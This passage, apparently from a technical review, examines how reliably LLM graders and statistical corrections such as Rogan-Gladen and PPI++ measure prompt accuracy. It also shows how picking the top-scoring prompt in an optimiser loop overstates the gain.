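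A class label leaves less room for judgement than a legal essay, but people can disagree even about whether an answer is right or wrong. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), three people marked each of 1,200 answers, mostly to questions about business and finance. All three agreed on 54%. The researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear verdict. That is reasonable for testing graders against known answers, but the dropped answers are probably harder to grade than the rest, so the graders' results may look better than they would on all 1,200.

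### Showing the grader the reference answer

Krumdick and colleagues used 160 questions with worked answers, both written by finance professionals, and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions. Five of those models then graded the answers, with and without a reference answer written by people. The table gives the graders' agreement with the human marks (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

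| Grader | Question answered correctly: no reference | With reference | Question answered wrongly: no reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the graders did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. Writing its own reference first didn't help GPT-4o, whose kappa on those questions was 0.13. This is a problem when one model is both task model and grader, because most of its wrong answers will be to questions it can't answer, which are the ones it grades worst.

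These models date from 2024 or early 2025. A current model would answer more of the questions correctly and presumably grade more of them well. But a prompt search with a strong task model has the same problem on harder items, since the remaining mistakes are on items that strong models get wrong.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that giving the grader a reference answer matters more than the grader's size. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions and had models answer in free text. On hard problems from the competition mathematics dataset MATH, they measured graders' agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters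 scored 0.97 with the reference answer.

People marked 800 answers from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two collections covering many academic subjects, and spent more than a minute on each answer. Small graders that were given a reference answer again agreed with the human marks nearly as well as a second person did. Much larger graders without a reference answer did clearly worse.

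That comparison favours the graders with a reference, though. The annotators weren't experts in every subject and could only mark answers by comparing them with the reference, so both they and those graders would repeat any error in it. The researchers also kept only questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single right answer, which removed more than half of the questions. Most classification tasks would pass this filter, except for their contested items.

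More recent checks on short answers agree with earlier ones. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grader given the reference answer matched a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with one right answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several.

A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references so that they reached a false conclusion. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' average agreement with the human marks was 0.69 with the right reference, 0.46 without one and 0.21 with the false one. They also found errors in an existing benchmark, where 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Model-written references that people had checked did nearly as well as human ones, at 0.61, so a tester can have a model write the references if people check them.

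Occasionally a grader detected that the reference was wrong and overrode it. This corrects the mark for one answer, but the tester no longer knows which standard produced the score. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal grader as one that applies the reference it receives.

Giving graders the source text can also improve their accuracy. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three graders check whether claims were consistent with a source text. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so using a more expensive grader did not make up for the missing text. On news summaries, balanced accuracy was only 0.552 when graders saw a correct reference summary instead of the source, and showing them both removed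 most of the source's benefit. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, so a difference from the reference is weak evidence of an error. A reference did help on the study's single-answer questions, which are closer to classification.

A grader is most reliable in classification when the tester already has the labels and uses the grader only to recognise them in free text.

### Whether a grader makes prompts look more alike

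The best argument for using graders is that they recognise right answers in unexpected wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this changes estimates of how sensitive models are to their prompts. Earlier studies had found that rewording a prompt can change accuracy by many points, and Hua and colleagues suspected that much of this change came from how the answers were marked.

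They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, which GPT-4o had paraphrased. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers with the reference in view. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (They give the range as 17 points, which is impossible for 12 scores with that standard deviation. It was probably 1.7.)

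The ranking of the models also became more stable from prompt to prompt. These are the average rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Grader, same models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (multiple choice) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, people then marked the answers from all 12 prompts. Their marks agreed closely with the grader's. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same mark under every prompt, which is good evidence that the large swings on that benchmark came from the scoring method.

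The largest effects are on the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options and never read a written answer. A model may give the highest probability to one option but write another when answering freely, so these effects don't measure the error from strict string matching. Only the NarrativeQA and MATH results compare the grader with a program that reads text. The grader helped a lot on NarrativeQA, which scores answers by the words they share with the reference. It made no difference on MATH, because the program already recognises equivalent expressions. A class label is much easier to normalise than a formula, so a careful parser should get most of the benefit without a grader.

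The prompts also differed less than the candidates in a prompt search usually do. Hua and colleagues varied the wording and answer format but kept the task's content the same, whereas an optimiser can add definitions and examples. Büssing and colleagues' gains of 13 to 25 points on Subj are much too large to dismiss as a by-product of marking. None of the six benchmarks involves sorting texts by sentiment or topic.

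The average score can also stay stable while individual answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly incorrect ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the human marks were the same under all 12 prompts for only 52% of the questions. A user who cares about particular kinds of questions may therefore do better with one prompt than another, even when their averages are similar.

The choice of grader can affect how sensitive a model appears to changes in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini graded the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own. For the other six models, the two graders gave nearly the same results.

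### Errors that lean one way

**Leniency.** Chandak and colleagues found that when DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were false passes. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested for the same problem in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Scores on a scale have a similar bias. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 graders rate responses to 5,000 prompts and found the ratings clustered near the top, because most responses look good when graded one at a time.

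Giving the grader a reference answer can make it too strict instead of too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law*, where grading relied on official answers, 92% of the disagreements with human labels were false fails, meaning correct answers that the grader marked wrong. False fails are more harmful than false passes when comparing accurate prompts, because the measured ranking of those prompts depends mainly on the grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it passes.

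*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) points out that graders prefer longer responses regardless of quality, and that an overall accuracy figure doesn't show this. The preference could also raise the score of a prompt that asks for an explanation. For *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) built 5,120 short factual items to test how graders treat hedged wording. The title suggests that confidence matters mainly when two answers are otherwise equal. If so, it should matter less for a grader that only has to check an answer for a known label. KC also describes a preference for the first response, which can't arise when the grader sees one answer at a time.

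**A model's own answers.** Krumdick and colleagues found that graders passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. The difference was largest when the grader had no reference answer or had written the reference itself, and a human reference reduced it. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference in graders with a reference, and neither did *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to how familiar the text is to the grader, in which case graders would also favor familiar text from other models.

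Self-preference needn't favour either of two prompts run on the same task model, since that model writes both sets of answers. But if it raises the rate of false passes equally for both prompts, it still shrinks the measured difference in their accuracy.

Graders from different developers often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, on 92 health-related marks that one grader got wrong, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if their errors had been independent. Agreement among graders is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An item that misleads the task model may well mislead the grader too, even when the two come from different developers.

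### Repeated marks and what they cost

A grader can also give the same response different scores on different calls. Lail tested GPT-5.4 graders on RewardBench 2, which has 1,753 examples, each with four responses, one of which is the best. The grader scores each response from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the best response scores higher than the other three. Lail compared using one score per response with averaging eight, and also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that named the main criterion, such as factual accuracy.

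| Grader | Calls per response | Criterion added | Success rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | no | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | no | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | no | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight calls cost five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input only once. Three calls give about two thirds of the gain from eight. Repeating the call helped even at a temperature of zero, raising the success rate from 72.5% to 77.1%.

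Much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. A tie for first place counts as a failure in this test, and averaging eight scores cut ties from 353 to 77. If the best response had won half of those 276 broken ties by chance, that alone would have added 8 of the 9.8 points. A grader that marks single answers as right or wrong has no ties to break, so the gain for classification may be much smaller.

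Repeats also can't remove errors that the grader makes every time. If a grader has a 90% chance of passing each right answer, the majority of three independent calls passes 97% of them. If it always fails the same 10%, three calls still pass only 90%. Lail's results suggest both kinds of error. GPT-5.4 mini chose the same winner as the full model's eight-call average on 65.1% of examples with one call and on 78.7% with eight, by which point agreement had nearly stopped rising. A grader can therefore be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small graders whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

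Combining different models could remove some errors that repeats don't, but the evidence is mixed. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, three graders together reached a kappa of 0.79 with human marks, higher than they reached separately. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the combined verdict of three models never beat the best single model and was up to 12.8 points less accurate. That comparison slightly favors the single model, because the researchers picked it using the same data. The graders in the first study had reference answers, so they may have shared fewer mistakes.

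At Lail's prices, the roughly 11,000 marks needed for a search like MOPrompt would cost about $37 with one GPT-5.4 call per mark, $190 with eight calls and a criterion, and $44 with eight calls to the mini model and a criterion. These figures assume inputs of about 580 tokens, which is more than a short review and a label would need.

A tester can also search for a better grader, as an optimiser searches for a better prompt. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, varied the grader's model, prompt and other settings to find graders that balance accuracy and cost. To save money, they evaluated many candidates cheaply and spent more on only some of them. They found graders built on open-weight models that were more accurate and cheaper than existing graders. Their graders compare two responses, so the same settings may not suit a grader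 that marks one label at a time.

Tuning a grader requires human labels, plus a separate set to test the result. One of Lail's rules for blending the mini and full models' scores reached 83.2% on the full dataset but 80.2% on held-out examples. That was below the 81.5% the full model had reached with eight calls and no blending.

### Predicting a score without running the prompt

The cheapest evaluator uses only a prompt's text, not the task model's answers, to predict how well the prompt will do.

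Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator*, built a proxy evaluator for prompts that ask Llama-3-8B whether a clause in a website's terms of service is fair to consumers. They ran 30 prompts on 500 clauses each and recorded which of the 15,000 answers were right. They then trained a small classifier on these records to estimate the probability that Llama would classify a given clause correctly under a given prompt. The classifier takes as input a numerical representation of the prompt and the clause, plus the reference label. During the search for better prompts, it scored each new prompt on 8,279 clauses, whereas the original method ran Llama on 200.

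Collecting the training data took as many Llama calls as scoring 75 prompts on 200 clauses, so the method saves calls only in longer or repeated searches. Scoring two prompts on all 8,279 clauses would have taken more calls. The researchers report that the search found prompts of similar accuracy at a lower computational cost.

That result is stronger evidence for the search as a whole than for the individual predictions. The classifier was trained on 15,000 answers but only 30 prompts, so it had little evidence about how wording affects accuracy. It could also predict many answers correctly just by learning which clauses are difficult for Llama, but if it learned nothing else, it would give every prompt the same score. To check whether the predictions can rank prompts, a tester would have to run a sample of new prompts and compare their actual accuracies with the predicted ones.

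Chen, Wang and colleagues (*A Unified Evaluation-Instructed Framework for Query-Dependent Prompt Optimization*, 2025) trained an evaluator for prompts that are each written for a single question. They collected 11,530 such prompts, ran each one ten times and recorded whether more than half of the answers were right. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict this from the question and the prompt. The model also predicts four other measures, including how consistent the answers are, which the system uses to decide how to rewrite a weak prompt.

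In the reported tests, the evaluator predicted success better than the alternatives, and rewriting prompts based on its output improved results on eight datasets and three task models. It suits a system that writes a new prompt for every question and can't practically test each one. But its training target is the same for a prompt that succeeds six times in ten and one that always succeeds. It can help discard prompts that will probably fail, but it wasn't trained to tell which of two good prompts is better.

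## Simulations and real-data tests of corrected accuracy scores

Researchers can check a corrected score only where they know the true accuracy, so they have tested the corrections on simulated marks and on datasets where every answer has a reference result. With the datasets, they hid most of the reference results from the correction and used them afterwards to check it. The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true accuracy in these tests as long as the grader's error rates are the same on the calibration answers and the test answers. When the calibration answers come from a different model, the correction can make the score less accurate.

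### Simulated graders with fixed error rates

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The grader marked 1,000 test answers, and the correction used 200 calibration answers, half right and half wrong. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%. The 95% interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where false passes and false fails nearly cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies.

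They then kept the test accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy of the calibration answers from 25% to 75%. Of the methods compared, which included PPI, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. By the formulas, PPI would be 10 points too low at 25% and 10 points too high at 75%.

The simulated grader had the same error rates in both sets by construction, so the test can't show whether a real grader's error rates stay the same.

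### How many human labels it takes

In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration answers are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, assuming the same grader, unlimited test answers and a pass rate of 30%. This case is extreme because a grader with a specificity of 0.7 passes 30% of answers even when all of them are wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Even then, their formula gives an interval of about 13 points for 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and it gets below 10 only with about 200 of each. If the grader passes 70% of answers, which corresponds to a true accuracy of 67%, a 10-point interval requires about 540 labels.

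A calibration set doesn't have to contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each, estimate the error rates, and divide the remaining labels so that

wrong answers / right answers ≈ (1/pass rate − 1) × √(false-pass rate / false-fail rate).

In their simulations, this rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split. For prompt A from the theory section (90% accuracy, sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80), the rule assigns 156 of 200 labels to right answers and 44 to wrong ones. With 1,000 graded answers, the standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.0 for an equal split. But the random sample in that section, with 180 right answers and 20 wrong, had a standard error of 2.7, so random sampling gets most of the benefit when the prompt is accurate.

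As the theory section showed, a corrected score can be less precise than the human labels alone. With unlimited graded answers and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, it is more precise only for true accuracies between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven current graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two responses. None was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences. Recognising a class label with the reference in view is much easier than predicting a preference, so graders should meet this standard more often in classification.

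### Less bias, but not always a better ranking

Lee and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena to estimate how often each of six chat models beat its opponents. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

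That imprecision matters for rankings, because some of the models' win rates were only about 6 points apart. With three other graders, the full order of the six models came out right in these shares of the splits:

| Grader | Votes used for calibration | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
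| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped when the grader ranked the models wrongly. GPT-4.1 already ranked them well, and with that grader, noise from a small calibration set did more harm than the bias that the correction removed. A tester who only wants to find the best prompt may do better with a good grader's uncorrected scores, but needs human labels to know whether the grader is good.

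Chen and colleagues compared the precision of the estimators. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan-Gladen's were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. On three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 41 to 49 human votes for calibration, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
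|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The intervals from all three methods contained the true win rate at least about as often as they should. The uncorrected intervals never contained it for some combinations of grader and models, but nearly always did where the errors cancelled by chance. PPI++ is clearly the best of the three methods here, but the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula, so the graders, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have saved no human labels.

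### A correction that made a wrong ranking worse

In the tests so far, the calibration answers came either from a random sample of the answers under test or from a simulated grader with fixed error rates. Fiedler studied the effect of calibrating on one model's answers and applying the result to another's.

The simulations gave two models a true difference of 5 points. In one series, the grader's J varied but was always 0.05 higher for the second model than for the first. The 95% intervals from the shared Rogan-Gladen correction missed the true difference too often, even at moderate values of J. In the other series, J stayed at 0.3 for the first model, and the difference in J between the models grew from zero to 0.3. At the largest difference, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ was calibrated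 separately for each model, and its intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time in both series.

Fiedler then had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right option. A random third of the questions served for calibration. The shared correction took its error rates from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the current model with labels already available and Gemma 3 a challenger with none. This table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points:

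| Subject and grader | True | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but the uncorrected scores put it more than 11 points behind, and the shared correction put it even further behind. The 95% intervals for the shared correction ran from −49.3 to −19.4 with Mistral Large and from −34.1 to −11.7 with Gemma 4. A reader would take either interval as strong evidence that Qwen was better.

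The reversal comes mainly from the difference in sensitivity mentioned in the theory section. Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen's right answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma 3's. This lowered Gemma 3's score by about 18 points, far more than its true lead. The shared correction then divided the resulting gap by the J for Qwen's answers, giving −12.7/0.382, or about −33.

Both graders had a sensitivity of 0.746 on Gemma 3's answers, which suggests that the cause lies in the answers. Gemma 3 may often have reached the right option with reasoning too thin to support it. The same could happen with two prompts if one asks for full reasoning and the other for a brief justification.

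### What separate calibration recovered

Separate calibration removed the wrong result that had looked certain, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate was then too imprecise to be useful. With Mistral Large, the estimate's interval in biology ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because J for Gemma 3's answers was only 0.094.

In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but made it nearly three times too large. Fiedler ran PPI++ for both graders, with half of the calibration questions and with all of them, and three of the four intervals lay entirely above the true difference. All four estimates come from the same random split of the questions, so the three misses are closer to one miss than to three independent ones. Because J is so low, the PPI++ estimate for Gemma 3, about 81%, is close to the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, while its accuracy on the test questions was 77%. The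 calibration third seems to have been unusually easy for Gemma 3, and the grader's marks were too uninformative to correct for that.

The problem was milder in mathematics, where the models were practically equal. PPI++ put them within a point of each other, and all its intervals contained the true difference. The uncorrected scores and the shared correction both put Gemma 3 behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

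Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing a calibration. In mathematics, this check found no clear difference because the intervals for the difference in J included zero. With Mistral Large, however, the interval for the difference in sensitivity alone was 2.1 to 9.9 points, which excludes zero. The noisier specificity estimate obscured this difference in J, so for accurate prompts it is better to check sensitivity separately.

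Fiedler also tested law and engineering. Across the four subjects and two graders, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected difference in all eight comparisons. PPI++ with the full calibration set was closer than the uncorrected difference in six. In the other two, the uncorrected difference was almost exactly right by luck. In engineering, for example, Gemma 4 scored both models about 15 points too low, and the errors cancelled.

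### One calibration for all systems, or one for each

Lee and colleagues favour a reusable calibration, while Fiedler favours a separate one for each system. Reuse requires fewer labels, and the calibration remains valid when the share of right answers changes, so the choice depends on how often real graders treat different systems' answers the same way.

More recent evidence suggests that a grader's error rates often differ from one agent to another. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents on 250 software issues. Three graders read each proposed code change, and the projects' own tests supplied the true result. Correcting the newer agent's score with error rates from the older agent's answers raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and increased the error in 59 of the 60 combinations of grader and agent pair.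 The graders' J was low, with medians between 0.19 and 0.38, so some of the increase is amplified noise. But in simulations where the grader treated all agents alike, the error grew by an average factor of only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

The more capable the agent, the more often the graders passed its failed attempts at a given issue. If the same is true of prompts, a grader will pass a larger share of the better prompt's wrong answers, and calibrating the grader on the weaker prompt won't detect the increase.

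Sometimes the grader and the reference apply different standards. In Li's test on customer-service conversations, the policy barred agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule constantly and GPT-4o rarely. The reference result did not depend on the rule, but the grader, GPT-6 Sol, often cited it when rejecting Claude's successful conversations. On the retail tasks, the grader scored GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead of Claude, when GPT-4o was actually 9 points behind.

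### From models to prompts

Lee and colleagues, Fiedler, and Chen and colleagues all compared models. None tested two prompts on the same task model, so applying their results to prompts is an inference.

There is reason to expect smaller differences between prompts, because the same model writes both sets of answers, with the same knowledge and much the same style. Most of Li's pairs involved a new model, though in some the agents differed only in their scaffold, the program and instructions around the model.

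The closest direct evidence is mildly reassuring. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one system's answers to learn how to convert a grader's scores into expected reference scores, then applied the conversion to four other systems. It worked for a copy of the original system, a premium version and a version with an engineered prompt, but it overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31. The test included only one engineered prompt, and it can't detect errors that the grader shares with GPT-5, which supplied the reference scores.

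However, the prompts compared in a search are usually close in accuracy, and close comparisons are the least reliable. *GAUGE* (2026) compared 25 agents and found that the grader Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs whose true success rates were within 10 points, and in 45% of pairs within 5 points. Some of these errors will be due to noise in the success rates themselves. When the rates were further apart, the graders were almost always right. A shared calibration is therefore probably safe for confirming that an optimised prompt beats a poor starting prompt by 20 points, but not for ranking two finalists.

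### The labelling bill for ten prompts

Suppose a search returns a front of ten prompts and the tester wants to calibrate the grader separately for each. The table assumes one minute per human mark, which is optimistic because the annotators for Chandak and colleagues took longer.

| Design | Human marks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One shared calibration set of 200 answers | 200 | 3 hours |
| One label per review, reused for all ten prompts | 200 | 3 hours |
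| 200 answers from each prompt | 2,000 | 33 hours |
| 239 answers from each prompt, as in Fiedler's biology test | 2,390 | 40 hours |
| 580 answers from each prompt | 5,800 | 97 hours |

The second row applies when only the class label matters, and there is then little reason to share a calibration. Calibrating separately takes 1,800 more calls to the task model and 1,800 more to the grader. The grader calls would cost about $6 at the GPT-5.4 prices in Lail's test.

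The larger costs apply when people have to judge free text or an explanation. Two hundred marks per prompt give each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points, which is enough to find a prompt whose score from the grader is far off, but not to rank neighbouring prompts on the front. The last row uses the number of items needed to detect a 4-point gap with human marks alone in the theory section's example. Adding a grader may not reduce that number much. When Li had reference results for both agents on 80 issues, adding the grader's marks through PPI++ narrowed the interval for their difference only from 14.9 to 14.2 points.

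Landesberg and Narayan propose a design that needs fewer labels, in which the tester uses one calibration for all systems and checks it on a small labelled sample from each. This check would catch a failure as large as the one in biology but miss the smaller differences that can reverse the ranking of two good prompts. In the theory section's example, a difference in sensitivity of about 3.5 points was enough to reverse the ranking. An 80% chance of detecting a change of that size, from 0.95 to 0.985, requires about 400 right answers from each prompt, which takes more labelling than calibrating each prompt separately on 200 answers.

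## Controlled optimiser runs: how choosing the best score exaggerates the gain

Even with correct labels and a perfect grader, the gain measured in a prompt search is usually too large, because the highest score usually reflects chance as well as a good prompt. The part due to chance doesn't carry over to new items.

### Why the best of several unbiased scores is too high

Suppose four prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each runs on its own random sample of 16 reviews. Each score has a standard error of 10 points but is unbiased, since it would average 80% over many samples. The highest of the four scores averages about 90%, so reporting it overstates the accuracy by about 10 points on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it.

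In a real search, all candidates normally run on the same items, so chance affects their scores partly in the same way. An easy set of reviews raises every score and has little effect on which prompt wins. The bias comes from the chance variation that differs between candidates.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, n the number of items, and v the error variance per item that is specific to each candidate. The formula then simplifies to

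average overstatement = κ × (v/n) / √(s² + v/n).

The factor κ is the expected value of the highest of several draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose four candidates have a true spread of 2 points (s = 0.02) and v = 0.05, which means any two disagree on about 10% of items.

- 16 items: 1.03 × 0.003125 / 0.0594 = 0.054, or 5.4 points
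- 100 items: 1.03 × 0.0005 / 0.03 = 0.017, or 1.7 points

Replacing v/n in the numerator with s² gives the winner's real advantage over the average candidate, which is 0.7 points with 16 items and 1.4 points with 100. With 16 items, the winner looks 6.1 points better than the average candidate, so nearly all of its apparent advantage is luck.

The formula describes the best-scoring candidate of one round on new items. Many optimisers accept that candidate only if it beats the current prompt, which increases the bias when most rewrites are bad. If the difference between two prompts is measured with a standard error of 5 points, a rewrite that is really 5 points worse than the current prompt will score higher 16% of the time, and its measured gain will then be 7.6 points too high on average.

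### Scoring every final prompt on 600 unused items

Hu and Tang tested this with a simple optimiser. A model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it receives the current instruction and four items that it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The program scores these on a fixed selection set, and the best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The same model usually writes the instructions and answers the items.

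The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K (solving mathematics problems). A program marked every answer against a reference label. Another 600 items per task, which the search never used, gave a close estimate of each instruction's true accuracy.

After exploratory runs, the researchers wrote down their design and five hypotheses before starting 336 new runs. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs were complete. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. This table shows averages over eight runs for the optimiser that accepts any improvement. The gap is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out items. Both are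 in points.

| Task and model | Gap: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, Qwen2.5 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

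The gap shrank from 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items to 1 to 5 points with 256. This decrease was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 is the most worrying case for a developer because, with 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points during the search although the instruction did not improve.

Most rewrites lowered accuracy. In exploratory runs that scored every candidate on the held-out items, the first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the task and model, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

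The formula predicts the average bias well but individual cases less well. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the average overstatement with 16 items was 9.1 points, and the formula, adjusted for the acceptance rule, predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the overstatement was 3.2 points and the prediction 3.8. On Banking77 alone, with 16 items, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction 7.0, but that comparison included only four accepted rewrites.

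### What happens when the selection set is reused

Each accepted rewrite can increase the amount by which chance inflates the current instruction's score. With 16 items, this inflation averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds, 11.8 over the next seven and 13.6 over the last ten. With 256 items, it was only 1.7 points at the end.

The growth slows, perhaps because an instruction with a lucky score is hard to replace. If the current instruction has a true accuracy of 70% but scored 80%, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 75% will be rejected unless its score is lucky too. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It would explain why later accepted rewrites were overstated by only 5.2 points with 16 items, whereas the model for new items gives 9.7. They don't claim to have proved it, because later rewrites may benefit from some of the same luck as the current instruction.

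Using new items in every round would prevent lock-in, but it would also remove some of the search's protection against bad rewrites. In a small test of this on TREC, with three runs, the optimiser accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, and the final instructions were no better.

### The hypotheses that failed

Two of the five hypotheses were that stricter acceptance rules would produce better prompts. One such rule uses earlier runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, shrinks each measured gain towards that average, and accepts the rewrite only if the result is still positive. If rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, and the standard deviation of their true effects and the standard error of each measurement are also 5 points, the rule accepts a rewrite only when its measured gain exceeds 5 points. With 16 items, the optimiser using this rule ended 2.1 points below the simple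 optimiser on average. The 95% interval runs from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above, which almost rules out a useful benefit.

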